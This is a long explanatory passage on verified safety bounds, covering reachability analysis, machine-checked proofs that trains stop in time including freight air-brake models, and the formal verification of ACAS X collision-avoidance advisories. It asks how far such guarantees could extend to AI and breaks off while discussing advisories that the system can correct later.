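# Verified safety bounds in engineering, and how far they extend to AI in open environments

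## What a verified bound is, and when it is tight or empty

A verified bound is a limit on a system's behavior that has been proved, or computed by a sound method, to hold in every case that a stated model of the system allows. A method is sound if its errors, including rounding, can only make the limit looser. Railways, aviation, power grids and chemical plants use such bounds to show, for example, that a train will stop before the end of the track it has permission to enter, or that the temperature in a reactor will stay below a given value. Engineers can obtain these bounds because equations of motion, circuit laws and balances of mass and energy describe the machines well. Some AI researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems and cite engineering as a precedent.

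Unlike a test result, a verified bound covers cases nobody has tried. Even a large number of random tests can miss rare behavior. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system with four modes of motion from 5,000 random starting points, and one of the modes appeared in only 6 runs. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

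### Model, specification and verifier

A verified bound needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides guarantees for AI systems into the same three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. One kind, a first-principles model, consists of physical laws, such as Newton's laws or the conservation of energy, with measured constants filled in. The specification states exactly what must never happen or must always hold. The verifier is a procedure or program that checks whether the system meets its specification within the model.

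Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, write the model as a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, w), where x is the system's state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and w represents influences that the controller does not set or predict, such as wind, friction or demand. The model only restricts w to a disturbance set W, and the guarantee must hold for every way w can vary inside W. The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from the given starting states under the allowed disturbances. Within the model, the system is safe if its reachable set contains no unsafe state.

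Exact reachable sets can be computed only in rare special cases (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022, *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*). Verifiers therefore usually compute an over-approximation, which includes every state the model can reach and possibly some it cannot. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the true reachable set, so the model is proved safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be unable to reach that state. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show this with two settings of an automatic insulin pump. For one setting, the analysis proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For the other, it cannot prove this, but that is no evidence that glucose ever exceeds the limit. To prove that the model can reach an unsafe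 state, verifiers need an inner approximation, which contains only reachable states.

Most computer-controlled machines are hybrid systems, which combine a computer's step-by-step decisions with continuous physical motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a logic for hybrid systems that has been used to verify train controllers, among other things. Its typical formula, P → [α]Q, means that if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every possible run of the system α. P and the model α contain the assumptions, and Q is the specification. A proof of the formula establishes the implication, but not that P is true or that α resembles any machine.

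### A vehicle that has to stop

A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 30 m in the 1 second its controller takes to react to an obstacle. The brakes then slow it at a constant rate b. By Newton's second law, the braking distance from speed v is v²/(2b). With b = 1.0 m/s², the braking distance is 450 m, so the total stopping distance is 480 m.

In practice nobody knows the braking rate b exactly, so the guarantee has to cover a range. Suppose engineers know that b is at least 0.9 m/s². The stopping distance grows as b falls, so the worst case is the lowest b in the range, and the bound is 30 + 500 = 530 m. The operator gives up 50 m of track compared with knowing that a vehicle brakes at exactly 1.0 m/s², but gets a usable bound that covers every vehicle in the range.

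Suppose instead that they know only that braking is at least 0.1 m/s². The bound becomes 30 + 4,500 = 4,530 m. It is still true, but if the vehicles are 2 km apart and the service needs 30 m/s, no vehicle may run. The bound also can't show that a vehicle will stop before it reaches a person 1 km down the line. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but so loose that it permits no useful action or rules out no harm.

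A different failure occurs when the proof assumed braking of 0.9 m/s², the operator set the gap at 530 m, and wet ground lowers the braking to 0.5 m/s². The vehicle now needs 30 + 900 = 930 m to stop, so it reaches the end of the gap at 20 m/s and collides with whatever is there. The proof is still valid, but the vehicle was outside the guarantee's operating domain, which is the set of conditions under which the guarantee is stated to hold.

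These two failures require opposite changes to the disturbance set, which must shrink if the bound is too loose to use and grow if the bound rests on a false assumption. If the engineers had allowed for 0.5 from the start, the 930 m rule would have covered the wet day but added 400 m to the gap on every dry one. Tightness alone is easy to achieve, because anyone can tighten a bound by assuming more and the proof will still be valid.

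The assumption can be easy to overlook because it is often just a few numbers in a table. One benchmark in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* by Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), which covers a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, requires proof that a car following a planned path will not collide. The disturbances are limited to deviations of up to 0.3 m/s² in the car's acceleration and errors of up to 2 mm in its measured position, far smaller than the errors of ordinary satellite positioning. Among the tools that reported success, CORA let the disturbances vary freely over time within their ranges, while JuliaReach, which does not support that, treated them as unknown but constant. The results table lists "Yes" for both, although the guarantees differ. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) notes that letting the input vary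 freely within its range may be unrealistic, and can enlarge the reachable set until the analysis is too pessimistic.

### Where the constants come from

Newton's second law yields the term v²/(2b), but somebody has to measure b, which depends on brake pads, tyres or wheels, load and weather. Every first-principles model has constants that must be measured, and a sceptic should usually ask first about those constants and the conditions under which people measured them. Physical laws alone may also not be enough to establish the fact that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws alone.

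Platzer's own teaching example contains a false constant. A ball falls from height H, and each bounce turns its speed v into −cv, where c, between 0 and 1, is the share of the speed that remains after the bounce. Platzer proves that the ball never sinks below the floor or rises above H. The proof uses an equation that stays true throughout, 2gx = 2gH − v², where g is gravity and x is height. This is conservation of energy with the mass cancelled. The proof also sets c = 1 to keep the notation short, though no real ball bounces back at full speed. This error is harmless because a ball that loses speed rises less high, but the error in the wet-brakes example is in the dangerous direction. Both proofs are valid, so seeing which conclusion still holds takes knowledge of balls and brakes, not of logic. As Platzer points out, renaming the ball's file as a car's and proving it again would not make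 any actual car safer.

One protection is a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether what is happening is consistent with the model. If it isn't, the monitor triggers a fallback, a simple action known to lead to safety, such as full braking. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) derives such monitors by proof, because even provably correct software depends on the model's assumptions about the physical environment and the effects of the actuators. A monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch early enough for the fallback to work. On the wet ground above, a monitor that first measures the braking rate when the brakes go on is too late, because the fallback relies on the same weakened braking. The monitor would have to detect the poor grip while more than 930 m of clear track remained.

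A guarantee can account for the chance of model error if that chance is known. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe over n steps deserves confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. The proof is the same in both cases, so ε has to be established separately.

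### Measuring tightness

A bound is tight when it is close to the worst case that can really occur. It can be loose because the verifier over-approximates or because the model's disturbance set includes disturbances that don't occur in reality. The 4,530 m bound is loose only for the second reason. A vehicle that brakes at 0.1 m/s² would need the full distance, but no vehicle in service brakes that badly.

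The looseness that a verifier adds to a bound can be measured when the exact reachable set is known. Haddad and Halder (2021), in *The Curious Case of Integrator Reach Sets, Part I*, derived exact formulas for a family of systems that includes the braking vehicle's model, in which acceleration changes speed and speed changes position. If the acceleration can take any value within μ of its midpoint, then after time t the reachable combinations of position and speed fill an area of (2/3)μ²t³. The smallest upright rectangle around that set has an area of 2μ²t³, three times as much. The rectangle still gives the exact furthest position, but it includes combinations that no driving could produce, such as the furthest position together with the lowest speed. It is therefore tight for a specification about position alone and loose for one about position and speed together. Haddad and Halder found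 a similar pattern in enclosures from a standard toolbox, which had the same greatest width as the true sets but a larger volume.

Wetzlinger and colleagues measure slack as a Hausdorff distance, which for an over-approximation is the furthest that any of its points lies from the true set. For linear systems, their algorithm keeps this distance below any limit the user chooses, even though the true set is unknown. For nonlinear systems, the results of different tools can vary widely. In one benchmark that Geretti and colleagues report, a seven-variable model of enzyme reactions, four sound tools bounded the same quantity at the end of the run with intervals of width 0.031, 0.060, 0.21 and 2.07. Each interval contains all the values that the model allows, so the true width is at most 0.031 and the widest interval is more than 60 times too wide. The widest interval took 1,942 seconds to compute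 and the narrowest took 5.1, so more computing time did not mean a tighter bound here.

Where no exact answer exists, engineers can search for bad cases and compare the worst one they find with the bound. A spacecraft docking benchmark in the same competition required the craft to stay below 0.05 m/s during its final approach. A counterexample showed that it cannot always do so, and three tools then verified a limit of 0.055 m/s. The true worst case in that model therefore lies between the two figures, and the verified limit exceeds it by at most 10 per cent. Few comparisons are this clear. When the worst case found is far below the bound, either the bound is loose or the search missed worse cases, and the gap alone does not show which.

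For an operator, the natural measure is lost performance. If vehicles travelling at 30 m/s keep 530 m apart instead of 480 m, the line carries about 9 per cent fewer of them per hour, ignoring their length. At 4,530 m apart, it carries 89 per cent fewer. On the line with a fixed 2 km gap, the loss is in speed. Under the assumption of 0.1 m/s², the vehicles could still run safely at just under 20 m/s, so the bound is vacuous only if that speed is of no use.

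Robots in crowds show the same loss in practice. In the freezing robot problem, a planner judges every forward path unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) cites experiments in which robots froze only at 0.55 people per square metre, but performance had already worsened threefold in crowds between 0.2 and 0.55. These planners had no safety proofs, but the mechanism is the same as with a loose bound. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), overly cautious predictions of where each person might go combine to block every path. Better predictions of each person separately do not fix this, because they leave out the way people make room for a robot. A model that includes this cooperation lets the robot move, but it also makes the robot's safety depend on people stepping aside,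 which is an assumption about behaviour rather than a measured constant.

### Outputs and outcomes

An output guarantee covers how a controller responds to its inputs, while an outcome guarantee covers what then happens in the world. For the vehicle, an output guarantee might be that the controller commands full braking whenever an obstacle is within 530 m. A programmer can prove this from the code alone, and it still holds on the wet ground, where the vehicle hits the obstacle at 20 m/s. Proving the outcome guarantee that the vehicle never hits anything requires a model of the brakes and the ground.

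Researchers have often verified only a neural network's outputs because that is easier. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) calls simple input-output properties "only sanity checks", since they do not guarantee safety over time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, criticise work on networks that advise unmanned aircraft on turning to avoid other traffic for the same reason. When they analysed the network and the moving aircraft together, they found cases that end in collision.

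### The question and the evidence

How far verified bounds can extend to AI in open environments, where nobody can list the participants, events and possible actions in advance, depends partly on how such bounds have fared in engineering. The questions for each bound are how tight it is, what it assumes, and whether the assumptions held. Proofs and worst-case computations can establish how tight a bound is within the model, and they require the assumptions to be stated explicitly. Checking whether the assumptions hold requires measurement. Althoff and colleagues describe one such test, which checks that the model's reachable set contains every recorded behaviour of the real machine. Operating records extend this check to years of service and to weather not encountered in testing, and accident investigations can identify which assumption failed. The same three questions apply when a guarantee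 depends on a driver, a written rule or an institution, but no equation of motion describes that part of the system.

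## Machine-checked proofs that a train stops in time

A railway's signalling system gives each train a movement authority, a stretch of track it may use, and the train has to stop before the end. Railway engineers call running past the end overshoot, which is a safety violation because another train may be standing there. Stopping too early is undershoot, which harms nobody but takes up track that other trains could use.

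Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, proved that trains never collide if each one stays within its authority (the track it has permission to use) and no two authorities overlap. This splits the safety of a whole network into two problems: ensuring that the signalling system issues authorities that do not overlap, which is a problem of discrete logic, and ensuring that each train stops in time, which is a problem of physics.

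The US regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), has numerical targets for both errors. According to Mitsch, Gario and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Train Control with Air Pressure Brakes*, a train must avoid overshoot with a probability of 99.9995 per cent. It should undershoot by no more than 500 feet if it was travelling below 30 mph, and by no more than 1,000 feet if it was travelling faster. An onboard computer predicts the stopping distance and applies the brakes if the crew has failed to act. The FRA's *Development of an Adaptive Predictive Braking Enforcement Algorithm* (2009) explains that many of the quantities that affect stopping distance are uncertain, so the software traditionally adds a safety offset to its prediction, which can cause needless braking. A verified bound on the stopping distance could replace the prediction, and the undershoot in feet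 would measure how tight the bound is.

### One control loop and its proof

The main train proofs use differential dynamic logic, the logic for hybrid systems whose typical formula is P → [α]Q. Researchers write them in KeYmaera X or its predecessor, KeYmaera. Both are theorem provers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. Mitsch and colleagues note that a group including Platzer has verified the logic's proof technique in two other provers, Isabelle and Coq.

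The controller is a loop. It compares the remaining distance with a computed stopping distance S, drives freely if more than S remains, and otherwise brakes. A simple version, which Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) use in *CESAR*, looks like this in the notation of the logic:

train = ((?(e − p > S); a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}

Here p is the train's position, v its speed, e the end of its authority, A its greatest acceleration, b its braking rate and T the longest time between two decisions. The question mark is a test, so the train may accelerate only if e − p exceeds S. The symbol ∪ means that the controller may take either branch, and the theorem has to hold whichever it takes. The braces describe the motion between decisions, which lasts at most T and never runs backwards. The theorem is

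e − p > v²/(2b) → [train*] e − p > 0

where the star means that the loop may repeat any number of times. A train that could still stop if it braked now will never reach the end of its authority, however long it runs.

The distance S allows for one more interval of full acceleration, followed by braking from the higher speed:

S = vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

The vehicle from the previous section travels at 30 m/s, brakes at 1.0 m/s² and reacts within 1 second. If its engine can accelerate it at 0.2 m/s², S is 486.1 m. The controller may still accelerate with 487 m left but must brake with 486 m left.

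A prover cannot try every number of repetitions, so the proof needs a loop invariant, a condition J that remains true after each pass through the loop if it was true before. The theorem follows if J holds at the start, every pass preserves it, and it implies safety. Here J is e − p > v²/(2b), which means the train can still stop before e. J holds at the start because the theorem assumes it, and it implies safety because v²/(2b) is never negative. The hard part is showing that every pass preserves J.

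The proof uses a differential invariant to show that a braking train can still stop in time. If one quantity starts out smaller than another and never grows faster, it stays smaller. While the train brakes, v′ = −b, so the braking distance v²/(2b) changes at the rate vv′/b = −v. The remaining distance e − p also changes at the rate −v, so a train that could stop in time when it began to brake still can. For a pass in which the train accelerates, the same comparison works with S in place of the braking distance and T − t, the time left until the next decision, in place of T. The argument uses the equations of motion without solving them, which matters for freight trains, whose equations have no usable solution.

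The theorem also holds if the controller may choose any acceleration between −b and A in the first branch, so one proof covers a cautious driver, an impatient one and a program that saves fuel. Engineers can also turn the tested condition into a runtime monitor for an unverified controller.

### An exact bound for a simple train

Platzer and Quesel began with the official specification of the European Train Control System, in which a trackside radio controller extends each train's authority as the line ahead clears. Their direct model of it was unsafe. The specification does not state the conditions that collision freedom requires, such as how far before the end of its authority a train must start to brake, so they derived them. The radio controller may change an authority only if a train could brake from the old speed limit to the new one within the added distance. The train itself must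 brake once the remaining distance falls to

(v² − d²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

where d is the speed limit at the end of the authority. For a full stop d is zero, and the expression equals S.

They proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. If the train starts to brake any later, at least one run of the model breaks the limit.

That bound is tight only if the braking rate is known exactly. Platzer and Quesel therefore proved a second version, in which wind, friction and other disturbances can make the train's acceleration exceed the commanded value by up to u. The formula is the same except that b − u replaces b and A + u replaces A, and the bound is still exact with these disturbances included. If u is 0.1 m/s², the distance in the example grows from 486 m to 540 m.

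A controller that never lets its train move would satisfy every safety theorem described so far. To rule this out, Platzer and Quesel also proved that a train can reach any point on the line if the radio controller grants the necessary authorities. The prover completed the central safety proof in 250 seconds without human guidance. However, the brakes in the model took effect at once, and the model had no terms for slopes, curves or air resistance.

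### Air brakes on flat track

On a freight train, the brakes engage gradually as a change in air pressure travels along the cars. Under the FRA formula that Mitsch and colleagues use, the brakes take about 24 seconds to reach full force on a 10-car train and 107 seconds on a 100-car train. A train that held 60 mph for those 107 seconds would cover about 9,400 feet.

Mitsch and colleagues, a group that included engineers from Siemens, proved two controllers safe on flat track. One treats the brakes as useless until the pressure change has reached the last car, and as fully effective from then on. That is false, but the error is in the safe direction. The other lets the braking force grow steadily, as the FRA model does. For a loaded train at 60 mph, the two controllers reserve these distances:

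| Cars | Delayed brakes (ft) | Gradual brakes (ft) | Difference (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,817 | 9,743 | 1,074 |
| 40 | 13,123 | 10,859 | 2,264 |
| 100 | 18,111 | 13,188 | 4,923 |

Both columns give verified bounds, but the simpler model alone wastes more distance than the FRA's 1,000-foot target allows, even on the shortest train. At 10 mph, it exceeds the 500-foot target only for trains of 100 cars. The tighter bound took more work to prove. Its proof has 59,998 steps, compared with 35,740 for the looser bound, and needed 216 lines of human guidance, compared with 107, largely to simplify the arithmetic.

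KeYmaera X also produced a counterexample to a plausible rule for a train that is already slowing down. The rule computes the braking distance from the lower speed that the train will have at the next decision, but the train passes through higher speeds before then, and these require more room to stop.

Mitsch and colleagues also proved a limit on undershoot for a version of the delayed-brake controller that brakes as late as it can. With their constants, the limit is about 9,400 feet for a 100-car train at 60 mph. This bound is valid but far too loose to show that the controller meets the target.

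They left out air, rolling and curve resistance, which is safe because these forces only help a train to stop. Leaving out slopes would be unsafe, because a downhill slope works against the brakes.

### The full freight model

Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, added slopes, curves and resistance. The FRA funded the work. The model's force equation is

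F_L − F_B − F_G − F_C − F_R = ma

where F_L is the pull of the locomotives, F_B the force of the brakes, F_G the effect of slope, F_C the resistance from curves, F_R the other resistance, m the train's mass and a its acceleration. The braking force rises in a straight line until it reaches its maximum. F_G and F_C are proportional to the train's weight and to the average slope and curvature of the track beneath it, so they change with its position. F_R follows the Davis equation,

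F_R = A_R w + B_R n + C_R wv + D_R v²

in which w is the train's weight, n is its number of axles, and the other four letters are constants that engineers have found by experiment.

The exact solution of these equations would give the tightest bound, but even with a constant slope and no air brakes, the solution for speed contains a tangent and an inverse tangent. No algorithm can decide every statement about such functions. Algorithms can decide statements about polynomials, though they become very slow as the polynomials grow. The controller therefore needs a polynomial that is never less than the true stopping distance, close enough to it to be useful, and simple enough for the prover.

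Kabra and colleagues built this polynomial in stages and proved a controller safe at each stage. The crudest version assumes that the whole track runs downhill at the steepest slope the line permits, and it ignores resistance and air brakes. If s is the acceleration due to that slope, the result is S with A + s in place of A and b − s in place of b, which is the same form as Platzer and Quesel's bound for disturbances.

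A controller that assumes the steepest slope everywhere leaves more stopping distance than it needs on gentle track. The controller has a map of the line, and slopes change gradually, so it can instead take the present slope and add the greatest change that could occur before its next decision. That change depends on how far the train travels, which depends on its speed, which depends on the slope. Kabra and colleagues avoided this circularity by first computing a crude upper bound on speed from the steepest slope. They used that bound to limit the slope just ahead, then used the limited slope to compute a tighter bound on speed. Further rounds would tighten the bound a little more but make the proof longer.

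The bound handles air brakes differently depending on whether the train stops before or after the braking force reaches its maximum. It treats resistance as constant at its value for the current speed until the next decision. This is safe only if the train would gain speed at full power, because resistance then rises and the train gains less speed than the formula predicts. If resistance is already strong enough to slow the train, the controller uses the formula without resistance.

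The proof still had to connect this formula to a real train, for which track slope, track curvature and resistance all change together. Kabra and colleagues imagined a "ghost train" that starts at the same speed as the real one. Its engine always pulls at full power, and its slope and curvature stay at the worst values that the bounds allow. The real train would have to match the ghost's speed before exceeding it. At that moment both trains meet the same resistance, but the ghost has the stronger pull and the worse track, so it gains speed faster and the real train cannot overtake its speed. Any limit on the ghost's speed therefore also limits the real train's speed, and the ghost's is much easier to calculate because its slope and curvature are constant. The human-written script for the full proof ran to 2,545 lines (Kabra, 2023, *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis*).

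### A loaded train in a trough

Kabra and colleagues tested how tight the final bound is by simulating a train of 75 loaded cars, weighing about 11,000 tons, that enters a trough at 60 mph. The track begins with a downhill slope of 0.5 per cent, which changes steadily into an uphill slope of 0.5 per cent at 7,000 feet. They tried 400 possible ends of the movement authority, 10 feet apart, between 4,000 and 8,000 feet. They compared the bound with the braking algorithm from the FRA's 2009 study.

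That algorithm predicts the stopping distance by numerical integration. It calculates the forces on the train, holds them fixed for a short step, moves the train forward and repeats. For 19 of the 400 ends, the predicted distance was too short. Holding the forces fixed overstates resistance, because the train slows during the step, and this makes the prediction too short. It also understates the braking force, which is still building up, and this makes the prediction too long. The error from slope can shorten or lengthen the prediction, depending on where the train is. These errors do not reliably cancel, and changing the length of the step only shifts the balance between them. Kabra and colleagues conclude that, for any setting of the algorithm, they can construct a case in which the prediction is too short.

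One of the 19 ends lies at 7,910 feet. With its safety offset, the FRA algorithm started to brake at 3,609 feet and stopped the train 2,021 feet short, about twice the permitted undershoot. Without the offset, it braked too late, and the train passed the end at about 5 mph and overshot by 9 feet. The verified controller, which uses no offset, braked at 5,368 feet and stopped the train 332 feet short. It had reserved 2,542 feet for a stop that took 2,210, an excess of 15 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the FRA algorithm with its offset.

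These figures describe a single end, which Kabra and colleagues picked because the FRA algorithm has trouble there, so they are not an average over the 400. They also come entirely from simulation.

### Known brakes and adequate locomotives

More importantly, the comparison favours the verified controller because it used the same braking force as the simulator, whereas the FRA's offset allows for real trains whose brakes differ from the estimate. Kabra and colleagues also set the controller's steepest slope to 0.5 per cent, exactly the steepest in the trough. A railway would have to enter a braking force low enough to cover its trains with weaker brakes. If that force were 20 per cent below the typical one, the reserved distance would grow by roughly a quarter, or about 600 feet in this example. That would bring a typical train's undershoot close to the 1,000-foot target.

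The FRA's target of 99.9995 per cent concerns this variation among trains. The theorem contains no probabilities, so a railway using it to meet the target would need evidence that the real braking force falls below the value the railway entered in no more than about 5 stops in a million.

The two freight studies show how much depends on that value. The train in the trough slowed at an average of 1.75 feet per second squared. Mitsch and colleagues say a loaded train needs 8,682 feet to stop from 60 mph at full braking force, which is an average of only 0.45 feet per second squared. A 0.5 per cent slope changes the rate by 0.16, so most of the difference must come from the braking strength each study assumed, although both took their constants from FRA reports. If a railway assumed the stronger brakes in the formula but ran trains with the weaker ones, a train that began braking 2,542 feet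 before the point where it had to stop would overshoot by more than a mile. Slippery rails, which appear in several accident investigations, cause the same kind of error even when a train's brakes work perfectly.

The proof also assumes that the locomotives are strong enough to climb the steepest slope on the line and to hold the train still on it. When Kabra and colleagues simulated a train with underpowered locomotives stopped on a 3 per cent downhill slope, it rolled forward until its air brakes had built up enough force to hold it. In another run, an underpowered train crossed a crest between two 3 per cent slopes. The theorem does not guarantee a safe stop in this case, but the verified controller still stopped the train 528 feet short, compared with 1,539 feet for the FRA algorithm with its offset.

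The remaining assumptions are easier to check. Slopes and curves, and the rate at which they change, must stay within stated limits, which a railway can check by surveying the track. The controller must make a decision at least every T seconds and must know the train's position and speed. The proof also uses exact real numbers, while an onboard computer rounds them. Kabra and colleagues left closing that gap to future work with VeriPhy, a tool that converts verified models into verified executable programs.

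### Automatic synthesis and industrial use

Experts had to find the conditions in these controllers before they could prove anything about them. CESAR (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) is a program that finds such conditions automatically for simple systems. An engineer writes the control loop and leaves the conditions blank. CESAR treats filling the blanks as a game in which the controller must stay safe whatever its environment does. If constant braking cannot keep the simple train safe, nothing can, so CESAR solves the motion under constant braking and obtains e − p > v²/(2b). It then permits acceleration whenever that condition would still hold after one interval of acceleration, which gives the test e − p > S. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a wider class of games and proves that a most permissive safe solution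 always exists.

Language models now do some of the expert's work. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 proposes a proof script, KeYmaera X reports where the script fails, and the model summarises the failure and tries again. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem, because KeYmaera X checks every step. The system proved all five test problems, none of which KeYmaera X could solve with its own automation.

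One of the five was a train with air brakes and Davis resistance but no slopes or curves. The first successful batch of runs took 44 minutes and cost $7. The system also synthesised a controller for this train, which cost $5.50. Its instructions were to ignore resistance and air brakes, so the result is closer to the simple bound of 2009 than to the tight freight bound.

No railway is known to use the verified freight controller. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System*, its developers' account, presents it as a proof of concept. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $50,000 for a study of its commercial potential, which ran from April 2024 to March 2026, and a US patent application, *Systems and Methods for Verifying Train Controllers* (2024), covers the method. The braking programs now in service on US railways are supported by different evidence. The Federal Railroad Administration,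 which regulates the railways, says that it and the railways agreed on a method for analysing the safety and performance of these programs, and have used it to show that the programs stop trains in time. Formal proof has been used in industry on metro lines in Paris and New York, but engineers there applied it to the discrete logic of train control, not to the physics of braking.

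## Proofs and exhaustive checks for aircraft collision avoidance

Unlike a train controller, which has to predict only its own train, an aircraft collision avoidance system also has to allow for a second aircraft flown by someone else, and it acts only through its own pilot, who may respond late. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has led the development of two such systems. The older one, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is compulsory on large passenger aircraft and applies geometric rules to the paths of the two aircraft. Its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), takes its advice from a very large table of computer-optimised scores. While the FAA was still developing ACAS X, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compared that table with proved safety conditions in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision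 Avoidance System*.

Both systems aim to prevent a near mid-air collision, which occurs when two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Researchers picture a flat cylinder, or puck, around the pilot's aircraft that the other aircraft, the intruder, must never enter.

### Advice from a table of scores

ACAS X's designers began with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for every current state and action. The probabilities describe how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. The model assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and also a small penalty to each advisory, because pilots may start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. A computer calculates the expected total score of every advisory in every state on a grid. In flight, the system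 estimates the current state, interpolates between the nearest grid points and issues the advisory with the highest score.

The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives only vertical advice. For a single intruder it has 16 advisories, which range from limits such as "do not climb" to instructions such as "climb at 2,500 ft/min or more". It can also display "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot.

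An optimised table is not necessarily safe in every state, since its scores balance a small risk of collision against many needless alerts. No table could be, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude may already be too close for any manoeuvre to separate them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore identified the states in which a given advisory provably prevents a near mid-air collision, and compared the results with the advisories in the table.

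### The safe region for a climb advisory

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, give the full derivation. Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a = g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised rate. The pilot may respond harder or climb faster than advised, so the slowest permitted response gives the lowest possible path. If the aircraft is climbing at v when the pilot responds and the target rate is V, both relative to the intruder, its height on that path after time t is

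H(t) = vt + at²/2, until t = (V − v)/a

H(t) = Vt − (V − v)²/(2a), from then on.

The first part is a parabola and the second a straight line. The puck travels along this path with the aircraft. Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, s the speed at which the two are closing, and h the intruder's height above the aircraft's starting point. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every time t,

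|r − st| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100.

The intruder is always either more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below the lowest path. An intruder above that path does not count as safe, because the pilot may climb faster than the minimum.

For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and closing at 800 ft/s (about 474 knots), and one is advised to climb at 25 ft/s. It reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 ft, and has gained 100 ft after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore provably safe if the aircraft are more than about 4,900 ft apart when the pilot responds.

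ACAS X's designers allow a pilot 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory. If the aircraft stays level during that time, the required distance is about 8,900 ft. If the guarantee must also cover a pilot who accelerates downwards at g/3 during the delay, the distance rises to about 24,300 ft. The disturbance set here, the pilot's behaviour over those 5 seconds, determines most of the bound.

The theorem has the same form as the train theorems, and Jeannin and colleagues proved it in the same logic for hybrid systems. If the intruder starts in the safe region for the current advisory, and is in the safe region for each new advisory when the system issues it, no near mid-air collision occurs. This holds for every acceleration that complies with the advisory, including those above the minimum. The theorem concerns flight in three dimensions, but the proof needs only two, because both aircraft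 fly straight when seen from above and their relative motion stays in one vertical plane. If they are not heading directly towards each other, that plane cuts a narrower slice of the puck.

The condition above refers to every future time, so it is convenient for a proof but too slow to evaluate billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues therefore traced the edges that the corners of the puck sweep out, wrote them as ordinary inequalities, and proved that these are equivalent to the original condition. They had first tried to prove safety directly from the inequalities, which was much harder. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this pair of formulas as a case study for a general method of proving that a rewritten model is still safe.

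### Checking 648 billion states

The table that Jeannin and colleagues examined, from a development version called run 13, has 648 billion states. Each state combines the horizontal distance, the relative height, the speed and direction of closing, both aircraft's vertical speeds, and the previous advisory. Because the safe region already accounts for all future motion, checking a state takes only some arithmetic. Ten 48-core computers finished the check in about 8 days.

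The first check used the strict condition, under which an advisory must be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. It covered the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous display was "clear of conflict". Jeannin and colleagues call a state a counterexample if the table's advisory fails the condition but another advisory would pass. They found 14.8 to 15.5 billion counterexamples, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. In another 10.4 to 13.5 billion states, no advisory passed. In the remaining states, about 86 per cent of the total, the table's advisory is provably safe.

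The 2015 paper divides a nearly identical number of counterexamples, 15.2 billion, by all 648 billion states, and so reports a share of only 2.3 per cent. Dividing by the later paper's total instead gives nearly 8 per cent. Neither percentage is the probability of danger in flight, because both count every grid point equally, however rarely aircraft are in that state, and the designers placed more points where encounters are more dangerous.

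### Advisories that the system can correct later

ACAS X's engineers objected that the strict condition raised false alarms. When two aircraft are far apart, the system deliberately displays nothing or issues a mild advisory such as "do not climb", and strengthens it only if the encounter gets worse. The mild advisory would be unsafe if the pilot followed it indefinitely, but pilots aren't meant to do that.

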